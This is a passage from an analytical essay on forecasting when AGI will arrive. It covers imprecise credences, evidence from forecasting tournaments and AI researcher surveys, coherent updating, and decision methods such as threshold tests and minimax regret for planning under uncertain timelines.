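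Another objection to Thornley's policy is that it gradually makes a person behave as if her preferences were complete. Once the researcher has given up the doctoral place for the job, she will refuse every worse version of the place, just as someone who preferred the job would. Thornley accepts this, though he thinks it could take a very long time. If it did happen, an observer who saw only her later choices might work out an exact credence from them, but with the same evidence about AI she would have acted on a different credence if the offers had come in a different order.

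Gustafsson may still be right that a perfectly rational person has no gaps. If so, the researcher ought to have a single credence, but she may not have one already, and his argument doesn't show which she should adopt. He also says he isn't trying to show that the preferences he criticises have bad effects, or that anyone is likely to meet such a trader. His argument therefore gives little support to Yudkowsky's claim that people defeat their own aims when their conduct fits no distribution.

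### What an observer can still infer

Choices remain informative if preferences are incomplete, but each one shows less. Suppose the researcher's range for early AI is 0.3 to 0.65, and she takes the job worth 4 either way. An observer who assumes that she has an exact credence will put it above 0.6. He can infer only that at least one credence in her range is 0.6 or higher, because otherwise the doctorate would have been better under all of them. This rules out a range of 0.3 to 0.5, but she may be far from thinking that AI will probably arrive within five years.

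He could learn more by varying the offer. If the doctorate's value in the late case were below about 5.7, every credence in her range would favour the job, and if it were above about 11.4, every one would favour the doctorate. Between those values, she could choose either. Someone with an exact credence of 0.6 would switch at 10. But if the researcher habitually keeps the job until every credence in her range favours the doctorate, she will switch at about 11.4, as would someone with an exact credence of 0.65.

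Yudkowsky's behaviour is an even less precise guide to his median. He has spent most of his life working on the dangers of advanced AI, which would make sense even if he gave AGI only a 10% chance of arriving before 2050, provided he thought it might kill everyone. Karnofsky also worked on the subject, with a median of around 2060. Someone confident that AGI is centuries away would be unlikely to do this work, but the work doesn't show whether a person's median is before or after 2050. If Yudkowsky is right that his median is well before 2050, he probably knows this from his own sense of how long events will take, and other people know it because he told them.

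The minister can also reject the safety programme without believing that the chance of AGI by 2035 is below 1%. If her range for that chance is 0.5% to 40%, the programme loses money at the bottom of the range, so she can reject it under maximality. But if she says that the chance is at least 5% and claims to care only about costs and savings, she can't consistently reject a programme that pays for itself at anything above 1%.

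## What the record of forecasts shows

The minister can infer only rough limits on her adviser's credence from the adviser's actions, so she would learn more from a stated figure. Whether she would learn more from "42%" than from "unlikely" is partly a factual question, and researchers have tested it on forecasts about world politics.

A number can prevent misunderstandings. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%. Their report to President Kennedy said only that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this thought readers would take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy read it as favourable odds. Writing "30%" would have prevented the mistake, but so would writing that the plan would probably fail. The Joint Chiefs may not have known enough to distinguish a 30% chance from 20%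 or 40%.

### Rounding off a forecasting tournament

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) tells the Kennedy story and then tests whether the extra detail in a percentage makes forecasts more accurate. Its data come from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The agency wrote questions with clear answers, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. Friedman and colleagues kept only the yes-or-no questions and the volunteers who made at least 25 forecasts in a year, which left 1,832 people, 380 questions and 888,328 forecasts.

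They calculated the Brier score of each forecast, then moved the forecast to the midpoint of a wider bin and scored it again. They did this with two, three and seven bins. The two bins represented phrases such as "we judge", from which a reader learns little more than that a claim is probably true. The three bins represented low, moderate and high confidence, so every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. The seven bins represented the lists of phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain", that US intelligence agencies have given their analysts. They averaged the scores within each question and treated the 380 questions as their sample, because one person's forecasts on the same question are not independent.

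The table shows how much worse the average Brier score became. Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year.

| Forecasters | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
| Everyone | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

Rounding hurt the best forecasters most. On the median question, superforecasters' scores worsened by 142% when their forecasts were rounded into two bins and by 10% with seven. These percentages look large partly because the original errors were tiny. Someone who says 2% about an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding that 2% to 25%, the midpoint of the lower of two bins, raises the score to 0.0625, which is 156 times as high but still fairly good.

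Forecasts lose much less accuracy when rounded to a good list of phrases. The list that US intelligence agencies adopted in 2015 also has seven bins, but the end bins are narrow, so "remote" covers only the lowest 5%. Rounding forecasts to that list worsened the average score by 0.7% for everyone and 6.1% for superforecasters. An adviser who used it would lose little accuracy, provided the minister knew which percentages each phrase covered.

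Rounding forecasts near the middle of the scale, such as 42%, also makes them only slightly less accurate. With seven equal bins, 42% becomes about 36%. Rounding the forecasts in that bin worsened scores by 2.3% on average, and by 7.0% for superforecasters.

Friedman and colleagues also worked out the smallest number of equal bins each person could use without a detectable loss of accuracy. The average superforecaster needed 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide. An ordinary forecaster of average skill needed about four. This method tends to underestimate the number of bins, because it counts a loss of accuracy only when the data show it clearly. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that one person can tell 42% from 43%. People made finer distinctions if they had taken an hour's training in probability, worked in a team or answered more questions. Education and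 skill with numbers made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for overall accuracy.

This is good evidence against the view that numbers about complicated one-off events carry no information. It is weaker evidence against giving a range, because an adviser who says "30% to 60%" is not claiming 45%, and Friedman and colleagues tested only what happens when a single number stands in for a wide bin. She might also think that AGI forecasters, who lack the superforecasters' practice, resemble the untrained volunteers, whose detail beyond a few bins added almost nothing.

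The forecasts were also short-term, made on average 76 days before the answer came. To check that very easy forecasts were not producing the result, Friedman and colleagues separated out the near-certain ones made in the last two weeks before each deadline and divided the rest into three groups by time horizon. The pattern broadly held in each group. But they say their data cannot show whether precision helps in forecasts several years ahead.

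### Forecasts over decades

Old long-range forecasts are hard to score. Open Philanthropy, which has looked into them, notes that many are too vague to judge true or false. Even a precise forecast may be hard to score if it depends on a statistic that a government has stopped measuring reliably by the time the date arrives.

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped run the Good Judgment Project, asked specialists and other well-educated people which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked where national borders would change. After the last deadline passed in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024).

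On nuclear weapons, experts forecast more accurately than non-experts, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They also did better than a formula that gave every country the same chance, set at the rate at which new nuclear powers appeared. That formula is hard to beat because nobody could have known the rate beforehand. When experts put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts, so they were not simply predicting danger everywhere.

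In forecasts about borders, experts scored 0.097 and non-experts 0.092. Both groups beat the formula, but expertise didn't help. Errors also grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons.

Some 25-year forecasts are informative. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports that specialists' 25-year nuclear forecasts scored 0.97 for telling events from non-events. Given one country that went nuclear and one that didn't, the specialists would have assigned the higher probability to the one that did about 97% of the time, compared with 89% for generalists. The follow-up suggests that the forecasters were unusually gifted and the questions were easy.

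Tetlock and colleagues are just as cautious. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. To give forecasters a fair chance, Tetlock and colleagues chose questions about things that change slowly and have known causes. They say they made success more likely by "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". AGI is a harder subject, since it would be new and the technology behind it is changing fast.

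Their results also show an error that AGI forecasters could make. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, it has a 41% chance of happening within 25 years, because 1 − 0.9⁵ is about 0.41. Most people who gave at least 10% for five years gave less than this formula implied for longer periods, perhaps because they stayed too close to their first answer. A person who gives AGI 10% by 2031 and only 15% by 2051 may be making the same error, unless she expects the yearly chance to fall, for example because she thinks current methods will either succeed soon or stall.

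In 1997, nuclear experts gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, and non-experts gave 13%. There was no such war, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had broken out by 2007, the experts would have done worse, scoring 0.85 on average against 0.73 for the non-experts (lower is better). Someone who gives AGI a low chance every year will likewise have an excellent record until the year it arrives, and we can't tell from that record whether the low estimates were justified.

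### The same researchers, two different dates

The longest run of data on AGI itself comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of its 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked them to assume that science would continue undisrupted, so the results leave out delays from a war or a ban.

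AI Impacts asks about the same technology in two ways. One question is when unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is when every *occupation* will be fully automatable. If machines can do every task, they can do every task in every job, so nobody should put the occupations later than the tasks. Yet researchers put them decades later:

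| Survey taken | Median for every task | Median for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the last row only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey, says that the researchers who ran it don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and wording may contribute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says that automating all labour also requires economic deployment, which would explain a delay between inventing the machines and using them. But the question is about when occupations could be automated, so deployment should affect the answers only if respondents ignored the wording. They may well have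 pictured real workplaces when they read "occupation" and test problems when they read "task".

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, and asks others for the chance within a fixed number of years. The answers of people given fixed years have tended to imply later dates. Someone with a settled probability distribution could use it to answer both kinds of question consistently. The gap is what one would expect if many respondents form a distribution only when asked.

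AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys says that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the surveys' methods. Careful methods can improve a sample, but they can't make "every task" and "every occupation" mean the same thing to respondents. One survey produced both 2042 and 2098, and a minister who heard only the first date would plan very differently from one who heard only the second.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran into another problem when it reported its own panel's forecasts. It had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. A reader objected that the experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would eventually say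 that each scenario *best matched* what had happened.

The difference is easy to miss, and one of the panel's forecasters admitted misdescribing the question. Two experts could both answer 23% while expecting different things. One might be sure that 2030 will be a borderline case, in which 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". The other might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will choose it, and otherwise expect nobody to. The wording "best matched" also makes "rapid" easier to choose, because 2030 could fall well short of the rapid scenario and still be closer to it than to the moderate one.

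One of the institute's researchers agreed that the text should include the "best matching" condition and promised to add it. A defender of the survey thought the original wording was only slightly inaccurate. The forecaster who had misdescribed the question still saw no better way to find out what experts think. The critic learned more from the experts' written reasons than from their percentages. One expert had favoured the moderate scenario because, if current trends held, AI would by 2030 be doing software tasks that take people weeks or months, but another expert could accept the same trend and call it rapid.

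Under a less demanding definition of AGI, some researchers say it already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said such a system already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. Yet 52.4% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental discovery, so at least 18% must have held that view while also believing that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. The poll was small and online, so the exact percentages mean little, but it shows how much the forecast date can depend on the definition.

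### Where the medians stand

A list of current median forecasts is of little use unless it includes what each forecaster is predicting. Several of these medians come from Ord's essay for Forethought.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Median | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | was 2061 in 2016 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | machines able to take over every occupation | 2098 | was 2164 in 2022 |
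| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | full automation of remote work | 2045 | has moved earlier since 2023 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | 2032 | not known |
| Metaculus users | AGI, by the website's own criteria | about 5 years away | was about 50 years away, five years before |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | has moved later since 2023 |

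*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds much the same pattern. Prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s, and the survey of researchers centres on the 2040s.

The researchers' figure of 2042 is also the oldest here, although AI Impacts published it recently. They answered in December 2024, 21 months before publication, so their answers don't reflect anything AI companies released in 2025 or 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 responses (about 10%), and analysed 1,580 of them. Portfolio adds that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to find respondents. Those people may know more about what is coming, but they may also be more inclined to believe in it, so it isn't clear that including more of them would make the median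 more accurate.

Forecasts overlap more than their medians suggest. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but each gave a fair amount of credence to the others' dates. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later, and Erdil has moved his earlier. They may both be getting closer to the truth by responding to the same evidence, or each may have given more weight to the other's opinion.

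The meaning of "long timelines" has changed. Ord credits Helen Toner, a specialist in AI policy, with pointing out that people with long timelines used to see no sign that AGI would arrive within 30 years. Many of those who now argue for long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can score these medians yet, but some shorter-term forecasts about AI have resolved. The clearest misses were underestimates of progress. Cotra's report greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, to an AI performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced results at that level in July 2025. On that question, the experts' Brier score was about 0.84 and the superforecasters'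 about 0.95, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

One question like this proves little. Judging forecasters only by the questions that have resolved so far can also mislead. Suppose that in 2023 people expected ten milestones around 2030, and that five will come early and five late. Any that have happened by 2026 came early, so the forecasts look too late even though they were right on average. Questions with a fixed deadline avoid this problem because they resolve whether or not the event occurs. The Olympiad question had a deadline, so it is better evidence than a list of events that came sooner than expected.

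The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave several milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028. These included an AI building a payment-processing website from scratch, writing a song that listeners can't tell from a popular musician's, and downloading and fine-tuning a language model on its own. The results will help show whether researchers still expect narrow milestones to arrive later than they do.

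Most forecasters who expect AI soonest haven't been tested yet, because their dates are still ahead. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said that systems amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. If "almost certainly" means 95% and they don't arrive by then, his Brier score will be 0.90. Kokotajlo's median for AI that could do nearly all remote work was once 2027, but he pushed it back before that year came, which suggests he decided it was too early.

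Past errors don't give the minister one correction to apply to every forecast. Most groups have predicted dates that were too late, and she has some reason to think that the dates in a 2024 survey are still too late. She has no such reason to move Kokotajlo's or Amodei's dates earlier.

### How a forecast should move

Metaculus users shortened their median forecast of the wait for AGI by about 45 years over five years. Forecasters should revise their estimates when they learn something, so a sceptic can't conclude from the size of this change alone that they never knew anything. A forecaster whose number never changes may be ignoring the evidence. The AI Impacts median barely shifted between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to about 2060, but then fell by 13 years in a single year, so the earlier stability was not a sign that researchers knew the date well.

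A coherent forecaster can't expect her credence to rise or fall on average. Her credence today has to equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. In the earlier example of the engineering milestone, the first adviser expected to move to 45% if AI reached it, which she thought 80% likely, and to 30% if it didn't. The average, 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 30%, is the 42% she started with. She will probably become slightly more confident, but the small chance of a larger fall balances this exactly. If the average had been 50%, she would already have had reason to say 50%.

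Some people expect to become much more worried about AI once they see very capable systems firsthand. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if they can already foresee that evidence and their response to it, they should be more worried now.

The same rule limits how often large changes should happen. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance by some date, and let *q* be the chance that evidence will later raise this to 50%. That possibility contributes *q* × 50% to the average of the forecaster's possible future probabilities. The average can't exceed 10%, so *q* is at most 20%. Now suppose Metaculus users gave AGI a 10% chance within ten years when their median was 50 years away. Five years later, their median was five years away, so they gave the same date a 50% chance. If they were coherent, they should have thought a change this large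 at most 20% likely. The change is surprising but not strong evidence of incoherence, especially since the group's membership also changed over those five years.

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median date. If 2032 ends without AGI and with no other news, the invented forecaster with a median of 2038 has 70 percentage points of her original probability left. Half of them fall before early 2047, so her median moves more than eight years later. She can see in 2026 that this is 70% likely. Her credence in AGI by 2035 still follows the rule, because a 30% chance of rising to 100% and a 70% chance of falling to about 17% average 42%. A median that moves later year after year is therefore not always a sign of bad forecasting.

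The researchers' median forecast for AGI moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, even though years without AGI should have pushed it later. Either the researchers learned something that outweighed those years, or the change came from the survey itself.

New wording can't explain it. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of earlier rounds. The respondents did change, with 738 people in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, so a different mix of researchers may account for part of the shift. But the answers to both questions moved together. Measured from the year of each survey, the median wait changed as follows:

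| Survey | Wait for every task | Wait for every occupation | Second wait divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38 years | 142 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 24 years | 93 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 18 years | 74 years | 4.1 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the two waits that researchers forecast fell by 37% and 35%. In the next round they fell by 25% and 20%. The question that uses the word "occupation" produces a wait about four times as long each time, but the news about AI shortened both waits by similar proportions. The minister can therefore trust the surveys more on whether researchers have shortened their forecasts than on which year they expect.

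A change in what an individual forecaster is predicting can be mistaken for a change of mind. Kokotajlo's old median of 2027 was for AI that could replace 99% of remote jobs, while his current median of 2030 is for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord confirms that Kokotajlo has moved his forecast later, but we can't tell how much later from the three-year difference, because the new standard may be harder to meet.

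Changes in a forecaster's estimate are easier to judge if she says beforehand what would cause them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked whether, in the next few years, AI could progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI was already outperforming human researchers on month-long projects.

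The 18% seems to be the superforecasters' figure. If it is, they can't consistently give AI more than a 44% chance of reaching that standard, because 18% of anything higher would exceed their overall 8% forecast for fast progress. Giving AI a 20% chance of reaching it would imply a 5.5% chance of fast progress if AI falls short. If AI does reach the standard and they still say 8%, they will need to name other news that lowered their forecast.

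## How to state and use an uncertain timeline

A forecaster who says what news would change her mind helps a minister plan for later. But the minister has to set this year's budget while arrival dates from 2028 to past 2080 are all still credible.

In his essay for Forethought, Ord thinks it is a mistake to argue over whether AI timelines are short or long, because nobody has enough evidence to determine the date. Since experts keep disagreeing, he says people should hold a broad distribution over dates and make plans that account for all of it.

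### Ord's case for breadth

Someone confident in a narrow range of dates must think that equally informed people who disagree with her hardly ever see things more clearly than she does. Ord replies that such peers see more clearly half the time. The experts' own distributions are also broad. Even Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs past 2050, and Ord's distribution, with a median of 2038, is wider still.

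Ord bases his broad distribution on what informed people believe, so he avoids Humbali's mistake of treating a spread-out distribution as modest in itself. He says one could do a lot worse than blend the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. Although he calls the uncertainty deep, he still gives exact chances, so he belongs with those who state a probability rather than those who hold a range.

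A single number hides most of this. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term:

| Term | Chance that AI arrives in it |
|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next | 35% |
| The one after | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A government that planned only for the likeliest term would be preparing for something Kokotajlo thinks 65% likely not to happen.

Listeners also misread a single number. A forecaster may mean her median, but Ord says most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He therefore prefers "no idea when" to "4 years" as a summary of Kokotajlo's forecast. He expects trouble in 2027, because many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction when its authors meant it as an illustration. Few people who remember the title will know how the year was chosen. One of the authors has explained that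 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that by the time he moved it to 2028, the draft was nearly final and changing the year would have taken a lot of work.

### Hedging and long projects

An official who hears that 2029 and 2050 are both credible may feel free to plan for whichever she prefers. Ord compares her to a mayor who learns that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Nor can the official wait for certainty, because she probably won't have it until AI is already changing the world, and by then she will have time only for hasty measures.

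Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by preparing for it somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least ready for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should hedge more. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk hedge too much and neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, finishing a doctorate or training students.

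His own example is a book. Planning, selling, writing and publishing one, and then waiting for it to have an effect, takes about five years. Ord used to think there wasn't time for another. But he gives transformative AI only about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. In general, if *p* is the chance that AI arrives before a slow project pays off, and the project is then worthless, it has to be 1/(1 − *p*) times as good as a quick one to be worth choosing:

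| Chance that AI arrives first | How many times as good the slow project must be |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |

Ord adds that a person's best option is often several times as good as her second best. He guesses that if her best option would take 5 to 10 years to produce results, it will still be her best about half the time after she accounts for AI timelines. It might not be, partly because few people work on AI safety now, so direct work today may be worth more than the same work later.

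Plans for late arrival also have to suit a different world. By 2035 the United States will be in the presidential term after next, and other companies may lead the field. American export controls may have backfired by giving China 13 years to build its own chip industry. People who warned about AI may have lost influence after so many years without a transformation. Ord concludes that anyone planning for 2035 should rely less on the details of today's politics and avoid statements that will discredit them if AI comes late.

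### Objections to Ord

One commenter accepts the broad distribution but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. He gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. By the table above, a five-year project would then have to be twice as good as a quick one to be worth choosing, and many would be if Ord is right about best options.

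So the commenter relies more on *leverage*, the amount of good an effort does if AI arrives at a given time. He thinks effort has more leverage if AI comes soon, because few people are working on the problem, the world will still resemble today's, and early arrival is more dangerous. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI comes early.

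Suppose work aimed at the next five years is useless if AI arrives later, and work aimed at later dates is useless if it arrives sooner. On Ord's 20%, the near-term work needs four times the leverage of the later work to be equally valuable, while on the commenter's 50% it needs the same leverage. This comparison is approximate because they are forecasting different milestones. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, also separates probability from leverage and questions the common view that short timelines have more leverage. Greater danger isn't enough to show that they do, because leverage depends on how far extra effort would reduce the danger.

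Another commenter doubts that people concerned about AI are hedging as well as Ord thinks. He says they do too much research that will be useful only if there is time to apply it, and too little to delay AI, which would help most if time is short.

Other readers object to Ord's milestones. He gives three examples of when AI becomes transformative: when it could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, when it has made half of people permanently unemployable, or when it has doubled the rate of technological progress. These could happen years apart, and people may argue about whether each has happened, just as they now argue about AGI. Ord replied that he knows of no crisp definition that would serve his purpose of estimating the deadline for work on AI safety. If he forecast when AI could do 99% of remote jobs, he would still have to work out how that date relates to the deadline. He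 might also get stuck on the last 1%, which could include jobs that people reserve for humans for legal reasons.

That is a good defence of using a vague milestone for one's own planning. It doesn't help a minister who wants to check the forecast later, and she could reasonably ask for a measurable milestone as well.

### The threshold test

Even a broad distribution can often guide a decision, because many decisions depend only on whether one probability is above or below a certain point. The **threshold test** is to find the probability at which the decision would change, then check whether the credible range includes it.

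Suppose one option is better by *E* if AI comes early, and the other is better by *L* if it comes late. If *p* is the probability that AI comes early, the first option has the higher expected value when *pE* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which is when *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *E*).

For the researcher choosing between a doctorate and a job, the threshold was 0.6 if the job was worth 4 either way, and about 0.43 if it was worth 8 with early AI. Say her credible range for AI within five years is 0.2 to 0.5:

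| Job's value if AI comes early | Threshold | Doctorate's lead at 0.2 | Doctorate's lead at 0.5 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 4 | 1 | take the doctorate |
| 8 | 0.43 | 3.2 | −1 | open |

If the job is worth 4, she can stop reading about timelines, because nothing in her range would change her choice. If it is worth 8, her range crosses the threshold, and she might learn more by thinking about whether the job would be so valuable with early AI than by refining her forecast. The table also shows that choosing the doctorate could leave her at most 1 worse off in expected value, while choosing the job could leave her 3.2 worse off, so a cautious person might take the doctorate anyway.

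The minister can apply the test to her advisers' disagreement. The safety programme that costs 1 and saves 100 has a threshold of 1%, so she can fund it without deciding whether the chance of AGI by 2035 is 42% or 10%. If the programme cost 30, the threshold would be 30% and the advisers would disagree about whether to fund it, so it would be worth paying to find out which of them is the better judge. An adviser who dislikes giving a probability could say only whether hers is above or below 30%.

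The threshold is only as reliable as the payoffs used to calculate it. If a policy might save billions of lives, the threshold falls almost to zero and nearly any probability will exceed it, which is the result Narayanan and Kapoor feared. The test can't settle whether to count such payoffs at face value.

### Robust decision making

People who won't give even a range can still compare plans using **robust decision making**, a method developed by Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. It grew out of a dispute there in the early 1980s about computer models of war. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged the models' supporters to predict the fighting before the British fleet arrived. The supporters refused, saying the models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody could trust the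 predictions. Lempert and colleagues answer that a model can help find where a plan would fail, even if it can't predict what will happen.

Decision makers first list their goals, their possible plans and what they are unsure about. Analysts then run each plan through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and use statistics to find the conditions that make it fail. The planners revise the plan and test it again, looking for one that does reasonably well across many futures, even if it is best in none. In an early study of climate policy, analysts tested carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology in 1,611 futures and found that a combination of the two was robust.

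Analysts often compare plans by their **regret**, the gap between what a plan achieves in some future and what the best available plan would have achieved there. The table gives invented results for three ways to spend a safety budget, with regret in brackets:

| Plan | AI in 2028 | AI in 2035 | AI in 2050 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency work | 10 (0) | 5 (3) | 2 (10) | 10 |
| Training researchers | 0 (10) | 8 (0) | 12 (0) | 10 |
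| Some of each | 6 (4) | 7 (1) | 8 (4) | 4 |

The *minimax regret* rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Here that plan is "some of each", and the minister can reach this answer without saying how likely any of the dates is.

But the minister can still work out which probabilities would justify her choice. If *p* is the chance of 2028 and the rest is split equally between 2035 and 2050, "some of each" has the highest expected value only when *p* is between about 29% and 50%. Below that range, training is better. The invented forecaster who gives AI a 10% chance by the end of 2028 should choose training if she wants the highest expected value. The minister may have good reason to prefer the mixed plan, such as a strong dislike of being caught unprepared, but she should know that the rule gives 2028 more weight than many forecasters would.

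### Choosing the scenarios

Choosing which futures to include also involves a judgment about likelihood, because leaving out a date treats it as too unlikely to plan for, even if the minister gives no probabilities. If she leaves out 2028 because it seems far-fetched, training wins because it has no regret in either remaining column. If she leaves out 2050 instead, emergency work wins because its largest regret is then 3, against 4 for the mixed plan and 10 for training.

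Adding every conceivable future doesn't solve this, because minimax regret would then depend on the most extreme cases anyone could invent. In the discussion of *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, an advocate of these methods agreed that the choice of scenarios can be arbitrary. He thought planning around wildly unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive, and that techniques for selecting scenarios exist, though they still require judgement.

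Some analysts avoid the extremes by counting the futures in which a plan's regret stays below a chosen limit. The result then also depends on how many scenarios they include. An analyst who includes one future for each of the next hundred years has in effect spread probability evenly over the century, and faces the difficulties of that prior.

The choice also depends on which plans are listed. Suppose an official adds a gamble worth 17 if AI arrives in 2028 and nothing otherwise. Its largest regret is 12, so the rule excludes it. But it raises the best possible result for 2028, which increases the mixed plan's largest regret to 11. The largest regret for emergency work stays at 10, so the rule now selects it, even though the three original plans are unchanged.

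Analysts can combine probabilities with robust planning. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) takes 100 model structures from published climate research and uses probabilities to average over the uncertain inputs within each one. It assigns no probabilities to the structures themselves and picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret across them. AI forecasters could similarly put probabilities on the growth of computing power, which they can measure, and treat biological anchors, trends in AI performance and Davidson's priors as separate models with no probabilities attached.

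The minister will still have to choose the models, but she can let people who disagree about the timeline help her. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several models and working out robust plans with the people those plans affect. If the table includes both AI in 2028 and AI in 2050, people who expect either date can't complain that the minister left it out.

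### Robust planning for AI so far

AI companies and policy researchers have adopted the general idea more than the method. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that a broad range of timelines is plausible, including very capable AI before 2030. It concludes that developers need an "anytime" approach, with safety measures they could put in place if such AI came soon. This requires judging that early arrival is plausible, but not putting a probability on it.

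RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models mostly drafted under human direction, recommends treating forecasts as scenarios. It compares this to how defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. It also recommends choosing in advance which events should trigger a review, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research.

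Such triggers can reduce the losses from a compromise plan. Suppose reviews let the minister move money in time to raise the mixed plan's result from 6 to 8 if AI arrives in 2028, and from 8 to 10 if it arrives in 2050. Its largest regret would fall from 4 to 2. But the minister may see the trigger too late to move the money if Yudkowsky is right that people rarely get more than two years' warning, or if companies keep their progress secret.

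In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes using robust decision making to prepare for AI accidents. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each file plans for responding to them. Some might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Companies that can't agree on the probability of an accident could still see each other's plans and coordinate their responses.

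No one has yet shown that the full method works for AI timelines. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 project proposal, suggests building a model that could test AI policies in tens of thousands of futures. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance and wasn't sure that policy organisations would have time to use the model.

### What to put in a forecast

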